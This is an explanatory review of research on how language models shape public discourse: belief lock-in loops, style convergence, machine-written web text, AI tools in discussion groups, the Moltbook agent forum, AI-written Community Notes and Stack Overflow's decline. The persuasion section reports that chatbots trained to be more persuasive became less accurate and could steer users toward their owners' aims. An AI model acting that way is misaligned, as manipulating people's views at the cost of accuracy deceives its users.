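Ideas are harder to trace than words because people can express the same idea in many ways. Qiu, He and colleagues (2025), in *The Lock-in Hypothesis*, looked for an indirect sign. They reasoned that models learn beliefs from people, repeat them to users, and then learn again from what those users say. If this loop reinforces popular ideas, the range of ideas in users' messages should shrink, and shrink faster after a new model version is released.

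They tested this on about 838,000 WildChat conversations from roughly a year. A language model extracted 5.4 million concepts from them, and the researchers sorted these into a tree, with related concepts on the same branch. Their main analysis covered the concepts most closely related to morality, politics or religion. For any two concepts in users' messages, they found the smallest branch that contained both, and then calculated

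diversity = 1 − log(average of T/B) / log T

where T is the number of concepts in the whole tree and B is the number on that branch. If the concepts have nothing in common, the branch is the whole tree and diversity is 1. In a tree of a million concepts, diversity is 0.5 if every pair shares a branch of a thousand.

Over the whole year, the diversity of these value-related concepts fell among people using GPT-4 but rose among people using GPT-3.5 Turbo. When the researchers counted concepts of every kind, diversity fell in both groups.

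The results for new versions were more consistent. The researchers had enough data for three dates on which the site switched to a newer version of GPT-3.5 Turbo or GPT-4. They tested for a sudden change in the trend at each date, because most other influences on users would change gradually. The trend in their main measure turned downwards all three times. For the last GPT-3.5 Turbo update, however, some other measures showed no clear change, and one pointed upwards.

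Qiu and colleagues also followed the most active 1% of users, in case the updates had merely attracted different people. All six measures suggested that diversity fell after updates, but only two results were statistically significant, and the result for the main measure was not (p = 0.07).

It isn't clear that the loop caused these changes. The researchers write that they don't know why the drops occurred, and something else may have changed around the same dates. Their explanation also assumes that each new version learned from recent users. Moreover, what people ask a chatbot about can change while their beliefs stay the same. Someone might stop asking about religion because they now need help with cover letters.

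Qiu and colleagues also worked out when such a loop could trap people in a false belief. In their mathematical model, n users each try to estimate some quantity from their own observations. An AI system combines their estimates and reports the result back, and the users treat it as independent evidence, although it contains their own earlier opinions. Let a be the weight that the AI system gives to each user's belief, and b the weight that each user gives to the system's, where 1 means as much as one's own. The group becomes certain of a false value if

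n × a × b > 1

A user's opinion reaches the AI system with weight a, then returns to each of n users with weight b. If n × a × b is above 1, the opinion's weight grows with every round until it outweighs new observations. With 100 users, this happens when a and b are both above 0.1.

How easily this condition is met depends on whether a stays the same as the number of users, n, grows. If the system averages its users' opinions, a is 1/n and the product is b, so the echo grows only if people trust the system more than themselves. The model also leaves out fact-checking and any information the system gets from other sources.

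In a simulation of the same idea, 100 copies of a small language model played people with opinions on subjects such as population decline. They repeatedly consulted an "authority", played by the same model, which had read all their opinions. In every run, the group's opinions converged near one extreme. The simulated people had instructions to update their beliefs according to a set level of trust in the authority, so the simulation shows how such a loop could work but not whether real people would behave the same way.

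### Where writing styles would settle

If people do adapt to a model, their styles could become almost identical or only somewhat closer. Thejaswi, Kulshreshta and Oettershagen (2026), in *Linguistic Monoculture in LLM-Assisted Language Use*, worked out what would happen under simple assumptions. Each author has a preferred style, which never changes, and feels some pull towards the style of the model. The author's writing moves step by step towards a mixture of the two and settles at

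(1 − λ) × own preference + λ × model's style

where λ is the strength of the pull. With a λ of 0, authors keep their own style, and with a λ of 1 they write exactly like the model.

Suppose two authors can each choose between a word and its synonym. Without the model's influence, one uses the word 20% of the time and the other 60%. The model uses it 80% of the time, and λ is 0.5 for both authors. If the model never changes, the first author settles at 0.5 × 20% + 0.5 × 80% = 50%, and the second at 0.5 × 60% + 0.5 × 80% = 70%. The gap between them shrinks from 40 percentage points to 20.

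Suppose developers keep retraining the model on equal parts of both authors' writing. Once the authors have reached 50% and 70%, the retrained model uses the word in 60% of cases. The authors then move to 40% and 60%, the next model to 50%, and so on. The model eventually settles at 40%, the average of the authors' original preferences, and the authors at 30% and 50%.

The gap is 20 points in both cases, so retraining moves the shared norm without bringing the authors closer together. This holds whenever λ is the same for everyone, because the model's style adds the same amount to each author's and cancels out in the difference between them.

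If λ differs between authors, retraining can widen or narrow the gap between them. If the model influences only the first author, the two settle at 50% and 60% with a fixed model and at about 33% and 60% with a retrained one, so retraining widens the gap. If it influences only the second, they settle at 20% and 70% with a fixed model and at 20% and about 47% with a retrained one, so retraining narrows the gap.

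Giving each author a personal model preserves more of the original difference. If a share ρ of each model's new training text comes from its own user and the rest comes from all authors, the original difference is multiplied by (1 − λ) / (1 − ρλ).

| With λ = 0.5 for both | First author | Second author | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| No model | 20% | 60% | 40 points |
| Fixed shared model | 50% | 70% | 20 points |
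| Retrained shared model | 30% | 50% | 20 points |
| Personal models, ρ = 0.5 | 27% | 53% | 27 points |
| Personal models, ρ = 1 | 20% | 60% | 40 points |

Thejaswi and colleagues also consider authors who choose λ for themselves. Each author gains from writing in the familiar style of the model (with strength b), loses by giving up a preferred style (c), and gains from standing out from others (d). If these values are the same for everyone and b is more than twice d, each author chooses

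λ = (b − d) / (b − d + c)

but the group as a whole would be best off with

λ = (b − 2d) / (b − 2d + c)

With b = 3, c = 1 and d = 1, authors choose a λ of 2/3, while 1/2 would be best for the group. They choose a higher value because an author who moves towards the model also makes everyone else stand out less, but has no incentive to consider that loss. This result assumes that the model is fixed and that the authors' styles differ from the model's in unrelated ways.

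The basic model leaves out some important influences. It assumes that authors learn nothing from friends, books or editors and that their own preferences stay fixed, so someone who stopped using the language model would eventually return to their old style. It also assumes that a retrained language model learns its style only from authors, which is why its original tendency to overuse the word disappears. In practice, developers also put each new language model through post-training, which can bring overused words back, as Juzek and Ward's experiment suggests. The basic model describes only style, and people who all came to write alike wouldn't necessarily think alike.

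Thejaswi and colleagues tested their equations only in simulations, with 100 artificial authors and 10 unspecified features of style. Nobody has measured λ for real writers, so the 0.5 in the example is arbitrary. To estimate λ, researchers would need to follow the same people for months and regularly collect writing they did without any help. Some of these people would use a fixed assistant, some a retrained one and some a personal one.

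## What machine-written text does to the quality of public discussion

People whose wording has grown more alike can still argue honestly and knowledgeably, so more similar wording doesn't show whether public discussion has become better or worse. That depends on what counts as quality. Researchers have measured the accuracy of claims, the variety of views, civility, the depth of exchanges, participation and trust, but nobody has measured them all in one place.

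Dolezal, Alam and colleagues (*The Impact of AI-Generated Text on the Internet*, 2026) examined new websites. Møller, Romero and colleagues (*The Impact of Generative AI on Social Media*, 2025) gave AI tools to small discussion groups. Holtz (*The Anatomy of the Moltbook Social Graph*, 2026) analysed a forum where AI programs write the posts. Li and Bakker (*AI Fact-Checking in the Wild*, 2026) tested AI-written fact-checks on X.

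| Part of quality | Measurement | Researchers |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | Share of claims that fact-checkers refuted | Dolezal and colleagues |
| Variety of views | Similarity in meaning between websites | Dolezal and colleagues |
| Civility | Dislikes; toxicity scores from software | Møller and colleagues; Li and Bakker |
| Depth | Replies to comments | Holtz |
| Participation | Length of comments and how evenly people contributed | Møller and colleagues |
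| Trust | Suspicion that others used AI; ratings from people who usually disagree | Møller and colleagues; Li and Bakker |

The measures of civility are the weakest. People can dislike a polite comment, and the toxicity software found very little toxicity in fact-checks by either people or AI.

### New websites since ChatGPT

Dolezal and colleagues aimed to sample 10,000 web addresses from the Internet Archive for each month from August 2022 to May 2025. They took the first archived copy of each page, allowed only one page per site, and kept English pages with at least one paragraph of 100 words. They used Pangram's paid detector to estimate how much of the text was AI-generated or AI-assisted.

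The researchers tested six common worries about machine-written text. For each worry they chose one measurement, calculated it for every month, and checked whether it rose or fell with the machine-written share. They also surveyed 853 US adults, about 300 of whom judged each statement.

| Worry | Adults who agreed | Measurement | Correlation with machine-written share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fewer unique ideas and viewpoints | 61% | Similarity in meaning between pages | 0.47 |
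| More false information | 75% | Share of checked claims refuted | −0.19 |
| Sanitized, artificially cheerful writing | 72% | Share of pages with a positive tone | 0.56 |
| Fewer links to outside sources | 70% | Links per 1,000 words | −0.12 |
| Longer texts that say less | 61% | How far software can compress the text | −0.02 |
| Individual styles disappearing | 83% | Shared three-letter sequences | 0.24 |

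Only the correlations for similarity in meaning and positive tone were statistically significant. The published survey shares for false information add up to 110%, so one of them must be wrong. If the neutral and disagreeing shares are correct, 65% of people agreed, not the published 75%.

To compare meanings, the researchers used a small language model that turns each text into a list of numbers, so that texts on similar subjects get similar lists. A similarity of 1 means that two lists point in the same direction, and a value near 0 means that the texts have little in common. The average similarity was 0.070 for pairs of machine-written pages, about a third higher than the 0.053 for pairs of other pages. Both values are close to 0, as one would expect of random pages on unrelated subjects such as plumbing and tax law.

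This kind of similarity is weak evidence that the range of opinion has narrowed, because it depends heavily on subject matter. An essay for a wealth tax and an essay against it would probably count as similar. Machine-written sites may also cover fewer subjects, since many exist to attract search traffic.

The same problem affects the finding on tone. Machine-written pages had an average positivity score of 0.70, compared with 0.34 for other pages, but the software read only the first 500 characters of each page. A shop's home page is likely to sound cheerful whoever writes it. If shops use chatbots more than hobbyists do, some of the difference comes from who uses AI.

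Another weakness of the monthly correlations is that the machine-written share grew over the period, so anything else that grew would correlate with it, whatever caused its growth.

To measure style, the researchers checked which three-letter sequences appeared in the first 2,000 characters of each page. Those sequences depend mostly on common words and the length of the text, so more frequent use of "meticulous" or "showcase" would barely change the measurement. The result therefore doesn't contradict the evidence from podcasts and news that some AI-favoured words have spread.

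All these results describe what people publish more than what they read, because the sample has only one page per site and Visokay and colleagues found that most of the growth in machine-written text was on obscure sites.

### Why the result on false statements is weak

The researchers didn't detect any increase in falsehoods, although most people had expected one. Their test was too small to settle the question. GPT-4o mini picked up to five checkable claims from each page, and 50 paid fact-checkers each checked the claims from five pages. That makes at most 250 pages and 1,250 checks, or fewer than 40 checks a month.

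Suppose that 5% of the claims on human-written pages are false, and 10% of those on machine-written pages. As the machine-written share grows steadily from zero to 35%, the overall share of false claims rises from 5% to 6.75%. If 38 claims are checked each month, the expected number found false rises from 1.9 to 2.6, while chance alone typically moves the count up or down by about 1.5. The expected correlation between the machine-written share and the number of false claims is then about 0.13, but with 33 monthly figures a correlation must reach about 0.34 to be statistically significant. So even if machine-written pages had twice the error rate of human-written ones, the researchers would have detected the increase only about one time in ten.

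The researchers could have learned much more from the same 1,250 checks by splitting them evenly between machine-written and human-written pages and comparing the two groups directly. That design would have had about a nine in ten chance of detecting the difference, or somewhat less because claims from the same page tend to be right or wrong together.

The test also counted only claims that the fact-checkers clearly refuted. This excluded vague or uncheckable claims, which may be common in AI text, according to The Decoder's *Researchers find AI text is making the internet more uniform*. Dolezal told 404 Media that AI could be "quietly increasing the volume of unverifiable claims".

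The public may therefore be right about false information. The survey statement was also about what people themselves come across, including social media posts and chatbots' answers as well as new websites. But attitudes to AI mattered. Across all six worries, people with a less favourable view of AI agreed in 91% of their non-neutral answers, compared with 71% for everyone else. Disliking AI may make people notice its faults, or they may dislike it because they have seen so many faults.

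*The Rise of AI-Generated Content in Wikipedia* (Brooks, Eggert and Peskoff, 2024) reports results from two AI-text detectors, each set to flag 1% of articles from before GPT-3.5. Both flagged over 5% of newly created English articles. The flagged articles were usually of lower quality, and many promoted their subject or took one side of a controversy. People who write about themselves on Wikipedia probably wrote poor articles before ChatGPT too, but chatbots let them write such articles faster.

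### Giving discussion groups AI tools

Experiments can separate the effect of AI from differences between the people who choose to use it. In January 2025, Møller and colleagues put 680 Americans into groups of five on a discussion site modelled on Reddit. Each group had three ten-minute discussions, about cats and dogs, the health benefits of oats, and universal basic income. The researchers randomly assigned each group either no AI or one of four tools based on GPT-4o:

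- a chat assistant in a sidebar
- conversation starters, which suggested ways to approach a reply
- feedback on draft comments
- ready-made replies, of which one agreed, one was neutral and one disagreed

Comments became longer with every tool. They averaged 19 words in the groups without AI and 29 in those with the chat assistant. Only conversation starters made participation more equal, which the researchers measured with normalised entropy:

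equality = −(p₁ log p₁ + p₂ log p₂ + … + p₅ log p₅) / log 5

Each p is one person's share of the group's comments. The result is 1 if all five people comment equally often, and about 0.76 if one person writes 60% of the comments and the others 10% each.

Within the groups that had conversation starters, comments written after using the tool had about 35% higher odds of getting a reply. This result is less reliable than the comparisons between groups, because people chose when to use the tool and may have saved it for comments that were likely to get replies anyway.

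Participants liked the discussions less. They gave more dislikes with all four tools, and found comments less informative and of lower quality in groups with the chat assistant or conversation starters. Møller and colleagues also report that people gave lower ratings to the replies they received, except in groups with ready-made replies. But when the researchers allowed for age, politics and other characteristics, only conversation starters clearly lowered these ratings, by about 0.3 points on a five-point scale. Conversation starters thus seem to have harmed perceived quality the most, although they also increased participation the most.

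Each tool had only about 27 groups, and the members of a group all reacted to the same comments. The analyses seem to treat their answers as independent, which would make the results look more certain than they are.

Participants may also have trusted each other less. They suspected 14% of the other people in their group of using AI when nobody had a tool, and 38% to 44% when everyone did. Yet only 13% to 16% of the comments in the chat groups contained text that also appeared in the assistant's answers. People who had a tool could guess that the others did too, so they may have become suspicious without noticing anything odd in the comments. Researchers could test this by telling some groups that AI tools were available to the other members without providing any.

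Møller and colleagues also conclude that AI lowered the quality of the later conversation, even among people who didn't use it. Their design can't isolate an effect on non-users, because everyone in a group had the same tool and a disappointing reply could have come from AI.

When people picked a ready-made reply, they chose the one that agreed 49% of the time and the one that disagreed only 21% of the time. Such replies might make a forum more polite but leave fewer objections in it, although people may agree just as often when they write their own. The chat assistant was more obviously useful, since 24% of requests to it overall, and 40% in the discussion of oats, were for checking facts. The researchers didn't measure whether this made the comments more accurate.

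### Moltbook, a forum for AI agents

If machine-written comments can make a discussion worse, the effect should be strongest on a forum that has no other kind. Moltbook, which launched in late January 2026, looks like Reddit, but its members are AI agents. These are language models connected to software that lets them act without a person approving each step. People set up the agents and can read what they post.

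Holtz analysed the 13,875 posts and 115,031 comments that 6,159 agents wrote in Moltbook's first three and a half days. About 95% of posts got a comment, and half of those got their first within 24 seconds. But 93.5% of comments got no reply. When one agent replied to another, the other replied back at some point in only 20% of cases, compared with 30 to 70% in some human networks.

Exact duplicates made up 34.1% of messages. Seven texts alone accounted for 16.1%, and some of them advertised a cryptocurrency.

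Holtz notes that Reddit threads commonly reach ten levels or more when a conversation develops, while none on Moltbook went beyond five. This compares all of Moltbook with Reddit's livelier threads, and many comments on human forums go unanswered too. A forum's first few days are also unusual, with thousands of new accounts trying it out.

Comments in a longer record were only a little better. For *What Do AI Agents Talk About?* (2026), Dube, Zhu and colleagues collected 2.8 million comments over 23 days. They classed 48% as mere acknowledgement, promotion or generic filler, and could not assign a topic to another 14%. They call the combined 62% low in substance, though a comment without a clear topic isn't necessarily empty. Only 5% of posts were acknowledgement, promotion or filler, so the agents were much better at starting discussions than at continuing them.

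In the data from Dube and colleagues, the most active 1% of agents produced 76% of posts and comments, and the top 10% produced 92%. Attention was less concentrated. *Structural Divergence Between AI-Agent and Human Social Networks in Moltbook* (2026) reports that the top 10% of agents received nearly half of all incoming interactions.

*MoltGraph* (2026), which covers 30 days, describes the platform as densely connected. Holtz describes agents ignoring each other, but also found that nearly all of them belonged to one connected network. These findings can be compatible, because such a network can form when many agents comment on the same popular posts, even if no two of them have a conversation.

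### Whether the agents influence one another

Li, Li and Zhou (2026), in *Does Socialization Emerge in AI Agent Society?*, tested whether taking part in Moltbook changed what agents wrote. They compared the meaning of posts over time, and checked whether agents' posts became more like posts that had done well or more like those of the agents they interacted with. They found almost no adaptation, which they call "interaction without influence", whereas members of a human community would be expected to pick up shared habits and respond to praise. They also found that no agents became lasting leaders.

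Li and colleagues compared the meanings of posts using the same small language model as Dolezal and colleagues. The average subject of the posts soon stabilized, but individual posts still differed greatly from one another, and new phrases kept replacing old ones. A forum written by machines therefore doesn't have to narrow to a few subjects, at least while different owners give their agents different personalities and tasks.

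Dube and colleagues offer an explanation for the lack of influence. They inspected OpenClaw, the software that most of the agents run on, and concluded that an agent's output depends mainly on its instructions, the text it is currently reading, and a file that describes its identity. An agent may echo a post it has just read, which other researchers had interpreted as learning from peers, but it keeps no lasting memory of its relationships. Agents with a better memory might behave differently.

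It is also unclear how much of Moltbook's content the agents wrote without being told to. Owners can write the identity files and instructions, so an agent that muses about consciousness may be doing what someone asked. Dube and colleagues cite an analysis in which four accounts had written 32% of all comments, which looks more like a few people running scripts than a community of agents. The cryptocurrency advertisements suggest that some owners hoped to make money. Holtz couldn't tell whether the heavy repetition of some phrases came from organised spam or from models getting stuck.

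Human forums with some machine-written comments won't necessarily develop as Moltbook did. People can still reply to a comment that a model wrote, and Reddit users mostly upvote long machine-written comments about as much as long human ones. Moltbook is more relevant to forums that people have largely left to their agents.

### AI-written Community Notes

The best evidence that machine-written text can improve public discussion comes from Community Notes on X. Volunteers write short notes with sources under posts they consider misleading, and other volunteers rate the notes. X displays a note only if people who usually disagree with one another find it helpful. In late 2025, X began letting AI accounts write notes too. X labels these notes as AI-written, and human volunteers rate them the same way.

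R Street Institute's *AI Writers on Community Notes* (2026) reports that 24 AI accounts wrote 31,464 notes on X from September 2025 to March 2026, 7.4% of the total. X displayed 18.0% of these notes, compared with 8.9% of human notes. Most notes never get enough ratings for a verdict. Among those that did, 88.8% of AI notes and 68.5% of human notes were rated helpful.

But AI accounts can write only about posts that enough users have flagged as possibly misleading, while people can write about any post. The AI notes may have done better because the posts they covered were more clearly wrong, or because more raters saw them.

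Li and Bakker avoided much of this problem by comparing AI and human notes on the same posts. They built an AI writer that used Grok to search for evidence and GPT-5 mini to write. Between November 2025 and January 2026, it submitted 1,614 notes, and people wrote 1,332 on the same posts.

On this comparison, X displayed 13.1% of the AI notes and 18.0% of the human notes. The AI writer had to wait for users to flag a post, so its notes usually came later and got fewer ratings, a median of 22 compared with 51 for human notes. X's formula lowers the scores of notes with few ratings. When Li and Bakker recalculated the scores using only people who had rated every note on a post, the AI notes scored slightly higher than the human notes, at 0.21 against 0.18. With these scores, there was no significant difference in how many AI and human notes would have been displayed.

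Individual ratings also favoured the AI notes, though not equally across the political spectrum. On a scale from 0 (not helpful) to 100 (helpful), politically neutral and left-leaning raters both scored the AI notes about 10 points higher than human notes, while right-leaning raters scored them only about 1 point higher. Li and Bakker describe the AI notes as having broad appeal, but raters on the right seem to have seen little difference.

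Raters praised the AI notes for good sources more often than the human notes, and less often called them argumentative or biased. They marked the two kinds as incorrect about equally often, so the AI notes' advantage seems to lie in sourcing and tone, not accuracy. Raters with criticisms called the AI notes unnecessary more often than the human notes (37% against 26%), frequently because the AI had corrected a joke or an opinion.

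### The argument that chatbots moderate opinion

Chatbots might also improve public discussion through the answers they give in private. In March 2026 the philosopher Dan Williams argued that social media had moved influence from experts to the public and that language models would move it back. Roper (2026), in *Can AI save the integrity of our news systems?*, quotes Williams calling them "a technocratising force". According to the Ukrainian news site Hvylya, the journalist Dylan Matthews had argued earlier that chatbots bring people's views of reality closer together after social media pulled them apart.

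Kotran (2026), in *Is AI a moderating our information landscape?*, argues that people who ask a chatbot instead of scrolling through a social media feed should get better information and see less of the political fringe. Many people now use chatbots to find information, including 42% of US adults according to a Pew survey. On the article's reasoning, feeds reward posts that get a reaction, whether or not they are accurate, while chatbots answer the question someone asks. Chatbot makers also need accuracy because lawyers, bankers and other businesses pay for their products. MediaCat UK's *Will AI calm us all down a bit?* adds that chatbots rely heavily on sources such as Wikipedia, which would also favour mainstream views.

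The argument depends on what the chatbot replaces, because people may gain if they stop reading angry posts but may not if they stop reading a good newspaper. Asking a chatbot in private also adds nothing to public discussion, and some question-and-answer sites have declined as people turned to chatbots.

In the best-known test, John Burn-Murdoch of the *Financial Times* used tens of thousands of people's answers to survey questions about policy and society to examine how chatbots shape political conversations (*Social media is populist and polarising; AI may be the opposite*). All the chatbots nudged people away from the most extreme positions. Kotran describes the test as a simulation, so it indicates which way chatbots' answers lean, but not whether real users change their minds or keep their new opinions.

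Several commentators dispute the conclusion. UnHerd (2026) calls the analysis "at best, questionable" by the standards of social science. In *Social media polarized us. AI is about to make it worse*, Brady and Finkel, who study polarisation, expect AI to increase it instead.

Some evidence suggests that conversations with chatbots can change political opinions. In *The Persuasion Machine* (2026), an episode of the podcast Scaling Laws, the researcher David Rand discusses experiments in which chatbots shifted opposition voters' candidate preferences by 3 to 10 percentage points, mainly by presenting facts and evidence. But models trained to be more persuasive became less accurate. A chatbot that can persuade someone to abandon a conspiracy theory could presumably also persuade them to support whatever its owner wants.

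### Uniformity and control

Moderate views aren't always correct, and people who get their facts from a few models would share those models' mistakes. Suppose 101 people each consult a different source, and each source is independently wrong on about 20% of questions. About 20 people will be wrong on a typical question, but the majority will almost always be right. If all 101 instead use one chatbot that is wrong on only about 5% of questions, each person is better informed on average. But on that 5% of questions they are all wrong, and nobody in the group has a source that would correct them.

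Burn-Murdoch compares chatbots to an earlier era of mass media. In a passage quoted in Language Log's *AI ↔ Social Media?* (2026), he writes that high barriers to entry gave elites and experts a monopoly on radio and television. Whether a return to something similar would be welcome depends on how much people trust those experts and who chooses them.

With chatbots, private companies make much of that choice. Hvylya reports that in Burn-Murdoch's test, Grok guided conversations towards the centre-right, while OpenAI's GPT, Google's Gemini and the Chinese model DeepSeek guided them towards the centre-left. All four moderated people at the extremes, but not all towards the same middle. A company could move that middle by retraining its model, and users might not notice.

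Williams compares chatbots to the expert "intelligence bureaus" that the journalist Walter Lippmann proposed about a century ago to gather facts and explain them to citizens and politicians. Hvylya points out that Silicon Valley companies own these chatbots. Kotran argues that the companies have a reason to make their chatbots accurate because they need paying customers. But customers can't easily check answers on subjects they don't know.

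Control over Community Notes is also becoming more concentrated. Li and Bakker cite a May 2026 count in which eight AI bots were writing half of all notes. Human raters still decide which notes X displays, but the bots' operators increasingly influence which claims get corrected and which sources the corrections cite. Of the human-written notes in Li and Bakker's sample, 2.6% cited Grok as a source. Elon Musk controls both Grok and X, so people are already using a chatbot controlled by the platform's owner to help settle disputes about posts there.

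## How much human writing remains available for training

The human writing already in archives remains available. *The FineWeb Datasets* (Penedo, Kydlíček and colleagues, 2024) describes a public training set of about 15 trillion tokens built from 96 Common Crawl snapshots, most of them older than ChatGPT. New human writing may run short, and models need it for whatever older text can't cover, such as a programming library released last year. Developers can lose it when sites block crawlers, though a licence can restore access. They can also lose it because people write less in public, which licensing can't fix, or because nobody can tell it from machine-written text.

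### Stack Overflow's decline

Stack Overflow, a public question-and-answer site for programmers, is the best-documented case of people writing less. Del Rio-Chanona, Laurentsyeva and Wachs (2024), in *Large language models reduce public knowledge sharing on online Q&A platforms*, counted its questions and answers up to the end of May 2023. Weekly posts had already fallen from about 110,000 in 2016 to 60,000 in 2022. They then fell to about 40,000 in the six months after ChatGPT's release.

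To separate ChatGPT's effect from other causes, the researchers used four comparison sites: the Russian version of Stack Overflow, a Chinese site for programmers, and two mathematics sites. ChatGPT was officially unavailable in Russia and China, and its free version was poor at mathematics, so it should have affected these sites less. The researchers then estimated

effect = change on Stack Overflow − average change on the comparison sites

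with each change measured in logarithms, so that large and small sites are comparable. Posting on Stack Overflow fell by 15% relative to the other sites on average over the six months, and by about 25% by the end.

Del Rio-Chanona and colleagues call the 25% a lower bound, because ChatGPT probably reduced posting on the comparison sites a little too. But the estimate also includes the effect of anything else that happened only to Stack Overflow in those months. Han, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *The Uneven Decline of Collective Knowledge Production*, mention one possible example, the site's ban on AI-generated posts soon after ChatGPT's release. Posts that moderators deleted under the ban may be missing from the counts.

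What happened later leaves less room for doubt. KIberblick's *Stack Overflow unter 1.000 Fragen im Monat* (2026) gives these totals from the site's public database:

| Month | New questions |
|---|---|
| March 2014 (peak) | 207,169 |
| November 2022 (ChatGPT's release) | 109,120 |
| December 2024 | 17,915 |
| December 2025 | 4,166 |
| September 2026 | 969 |

The decline began long before ChatGPT, and many programmers blame the site's habit of closing questions as duplicates and its harsh tone towards beginners. The number of questions asked each month fell by an average of 7% a year between the peak and ChatGPT's release, and by about 70% a year afterwards. The database leaves out deleted questions, and older questions have had more time to be deleted, so the real fall is probably slightly steeper.

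Easy questions have disappeared fastest, but advanced ones have become much rarer too. Han and colleagues had an AI system sort 54,600 questions about the programming language Python by difficulty. Basic questions fell from about a third of the total before ChatGPT's release to 7% three years later, while advanced ones rose from about 15% to 54%. The researchers conclude that complex and less common knowledge persists. However, the total number of questions collapsed over the same period. If the same shares held across the whole site, basic questions fell from about 37,000 a month to under 300, and advanced ones from about 16,000 to 2,200.

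Han and colleagues also report that the loss of easy questions is concentrated in subjects with many earlier posts, where models presumably perform best, but the evidence for this is weaker. After ChatGPT's release, the weekly decline in the share of basic questions steepened by 0.13 percentage points among the most common tags (the labels users attach to questions) and by 0.11 among the rarest. Only the figure for common tags was statistically significant. But the rarest tags account for about 0.2% of the tags users attached, so a real decline there would be hard to detect.

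Who stopped posting is less clear. Del Rio-Chanona and colleagues found similar declines in posting among new and experienced users, and no significant change in how users voted on posts, so ChatGPT wasn't replacing only poor or repetitive posts. The News International's *AI is driving experts away from online communities, research finds* (2026) describes a University of Auckland study that followed 24,304 contributors for 17 months and found that people with high reputations were disproportionately likely to leave. These findings could both be right, because reputation depends largely on votes, whereas del Rio-Chanona and colleagues measured experience by the number of earlier posts.

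Stack Overflow disputes that knowledge is disappearing. Slashdot's *Stack Overflow* (2026) quotes the company's reply that developers reach its content through other tools and now ask it more advanced questions. In its latest survey, 64% of respondents said they visited less often for simple questions. Over 30,000 people took part, according to Stack Overflow's *The results of the 2026 Developer Survey are here!* (2026), though people who have abandoned the site probably seldom answer its surveys. The company also points out that its content helps to train AI models. But most of that content is old, and the site gets fewer than 1,000 new questions a month, which add little to it.

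### No similar fall on Reddit

Posting on Reddit's advice forums did not decline over the same six months. For *Informational Help-Seeking on Reddit Did Not Decline After ChatGPT*, Ibrahim and Zaki (2026) chose 26 subreddits whose questions a chatbot could plausibly answer, such as r/legaladvice, r/techsupport and r/learnpython. They compared these with 90 hobby subreddits, such as r/knitting and r/houseplants, where people mostly chat or share projects and photos. To account for seasonal swings, they compared December 2022 to May 2023 with the same months a year earlier.

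Posts in the advice subreddits rose by an estimated 5.1% relative to those in the hobby subreddits (95% interval about −3% to +14%). That doesn't establish a rise, but it is hard to reconcile with a fall like Stack Overflow's.

Ibrahim and Zaki then repeated the calculation for 66 earlier dates, when ChatGPT can't have had any effect. The results show how far groups of subreddits drift apart without it. For the advice subreddits, the drift averaged close to zero but ranged from −12% to +10%. Even if it had been +10% around ChatGPT's release, it would have hidden a decline of only about 4%.

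The earlier dates also show that the largest fall in the study continued an older trend. Six subreddits for casual curiosity, such as r/explainlikeimfive, lost 18% of their posts relative to the hobby subreddits, as they might if people were taking their questions to ChatGPT, but they had already been losing about 18% a year for at least five years. Ibrahim and Zaki argue that a decline already under way could have produced any of the published estimates of ChatGPT's effect on forums, including the 25% for Stack Overflow. For Stack Overflow, this can explain only the first months, because the site's long decline has been much steeper since ChatGPT's release.

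Machine-written posts could have kept Reddit's totals steady while people left. To check this, the researchers ran the detector Fast-DetectGPT on 274,411 posts from 2021–2022 and 2024–2025. They compared average scores instead of labelling individual posts, so that any constant bias in the detector would cancel out. The machine-written share rose by an estimated 2 to 3 percentage points more in the advice subreddits than in the hobby ones. A difference of about 5 points would have made the counts compatible with an 8% fall in human posts, the smallest that other researchers had reported for Reddit. A difference that large remains possible if much of the text came from models that are hard to detect, since the highest interval reaches 6.5 points.

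Over the longer period from 2021–2022 to 2024–2025, posts in the advice subreddits rose by 24% relative to the hobby ones. Ibrahim and Zaki don't attribute the rise to ChatGPT. Google licensed Reddit's content in February 2024 and introduced AI-written summaries above its search results that May, and both may have changed how many people reached Reddit.

Question topics don't fully explain why the two sites differ, because several of the advice subreddits are about programming. Those few could have declined without lowering the average much, but Ibrahim and Zaki also cite work by Burtch, Lee and Chen that found no decline in Reddit's developer communities.

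The two sites' different rules are a more likely reason. Someone who isn't sure whether a question meets Stack Overflow's strict standards may ask a chatbot instead, because it won't close the question as a duplicate. On Reddit, people can describe a messy situation and hear from others who have been through it. The harm a wrong answer could do probably matters too. A programmer can test a chatbot's code by running it, but a tenant in a dispute with a landlord can't check its advice as quickly.

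Wikipedia may have lost some human contributions. Nettasinghe and Zhao fitted their equations for shared knowledge to Wikipedia before and after ChatGPT's release, and found that people added less after the release while language models added more. The drift on Reddit suggests that human contributions might have fallen even without ChatGPT.

### How private answers could shrink public knowledge

Some researchers have modelled what would happen if private answers replaced public discussion on a large scale, and they call the possible result knowledge collapse. In Andrew Peterson's 2024 model, people can either rely on an AI system, which takes little effort, or search more widely themselves. The AI system mostly returns common views. If enough people choose it because it is easier, fewer of them come across rare facts and views, and fewer pass them on.

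Acemoglu, Kong and Ozdaglar's 2026 model covers both the effort people make and the amount of shared knowledge. Kallel and El Louadi (2026), in *The tragedy of the cognitive commons*, explain it with the example of a doctor. Working through a difficult diagnosis helps the patient and also adds a little to general medical knowledge. The doctor makes all the effort, but everyone shares the added knowledge, so people make less effort than would be best for everyone, even without AI. If an AI system supplies the diagnosis, the doctor has less reason to make the effort, and medicine loses the knowledge it would have added.

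Kallel and El Louadi reduce the process to an equation, which is simpler than the original model:

next year's G = (1 − δ)G + λe

G is the stock of general knowledge, δ is the share of it lost each year, e is people's average effort, and λ is the amount each unit of effort adds to the stock. The stock stops changing when additions (λe) equal losses (δG), which happens at G = λe/δ.

Suppose δ and λ are both 0.1 and people make an effort of 0.8, which keeps the stock at 0.8. If AI halves their effort to 0.4, the stock falls to 0.76 after one year, 0.54 after ten, and eventually 0.4. People would enjoy the convenience immediately, long before they noticed the loss.

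The loss of general knowledge can also lead to further loss. A precise test result is of little use to someone who knows no medicine. Similarly, when general knowledge shrinks, people gain less from working out the details of a case, so they make even less effort. The AI system's answers also get worse, because they depend on the same general knowledge. Below a certain threshold, that knowledge no longer recovers and declines towards a much lower level.

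As a result, making AI more accurate beyond some point can leave people worse off in the model. Each improvement still gives them better answers, but the damage to shared knowledge outweighs the benefit. Kallel and El Louadi stress that popular summaries have turned this into a claim that accurate AI is always harmful, which doesn't follow from the model.

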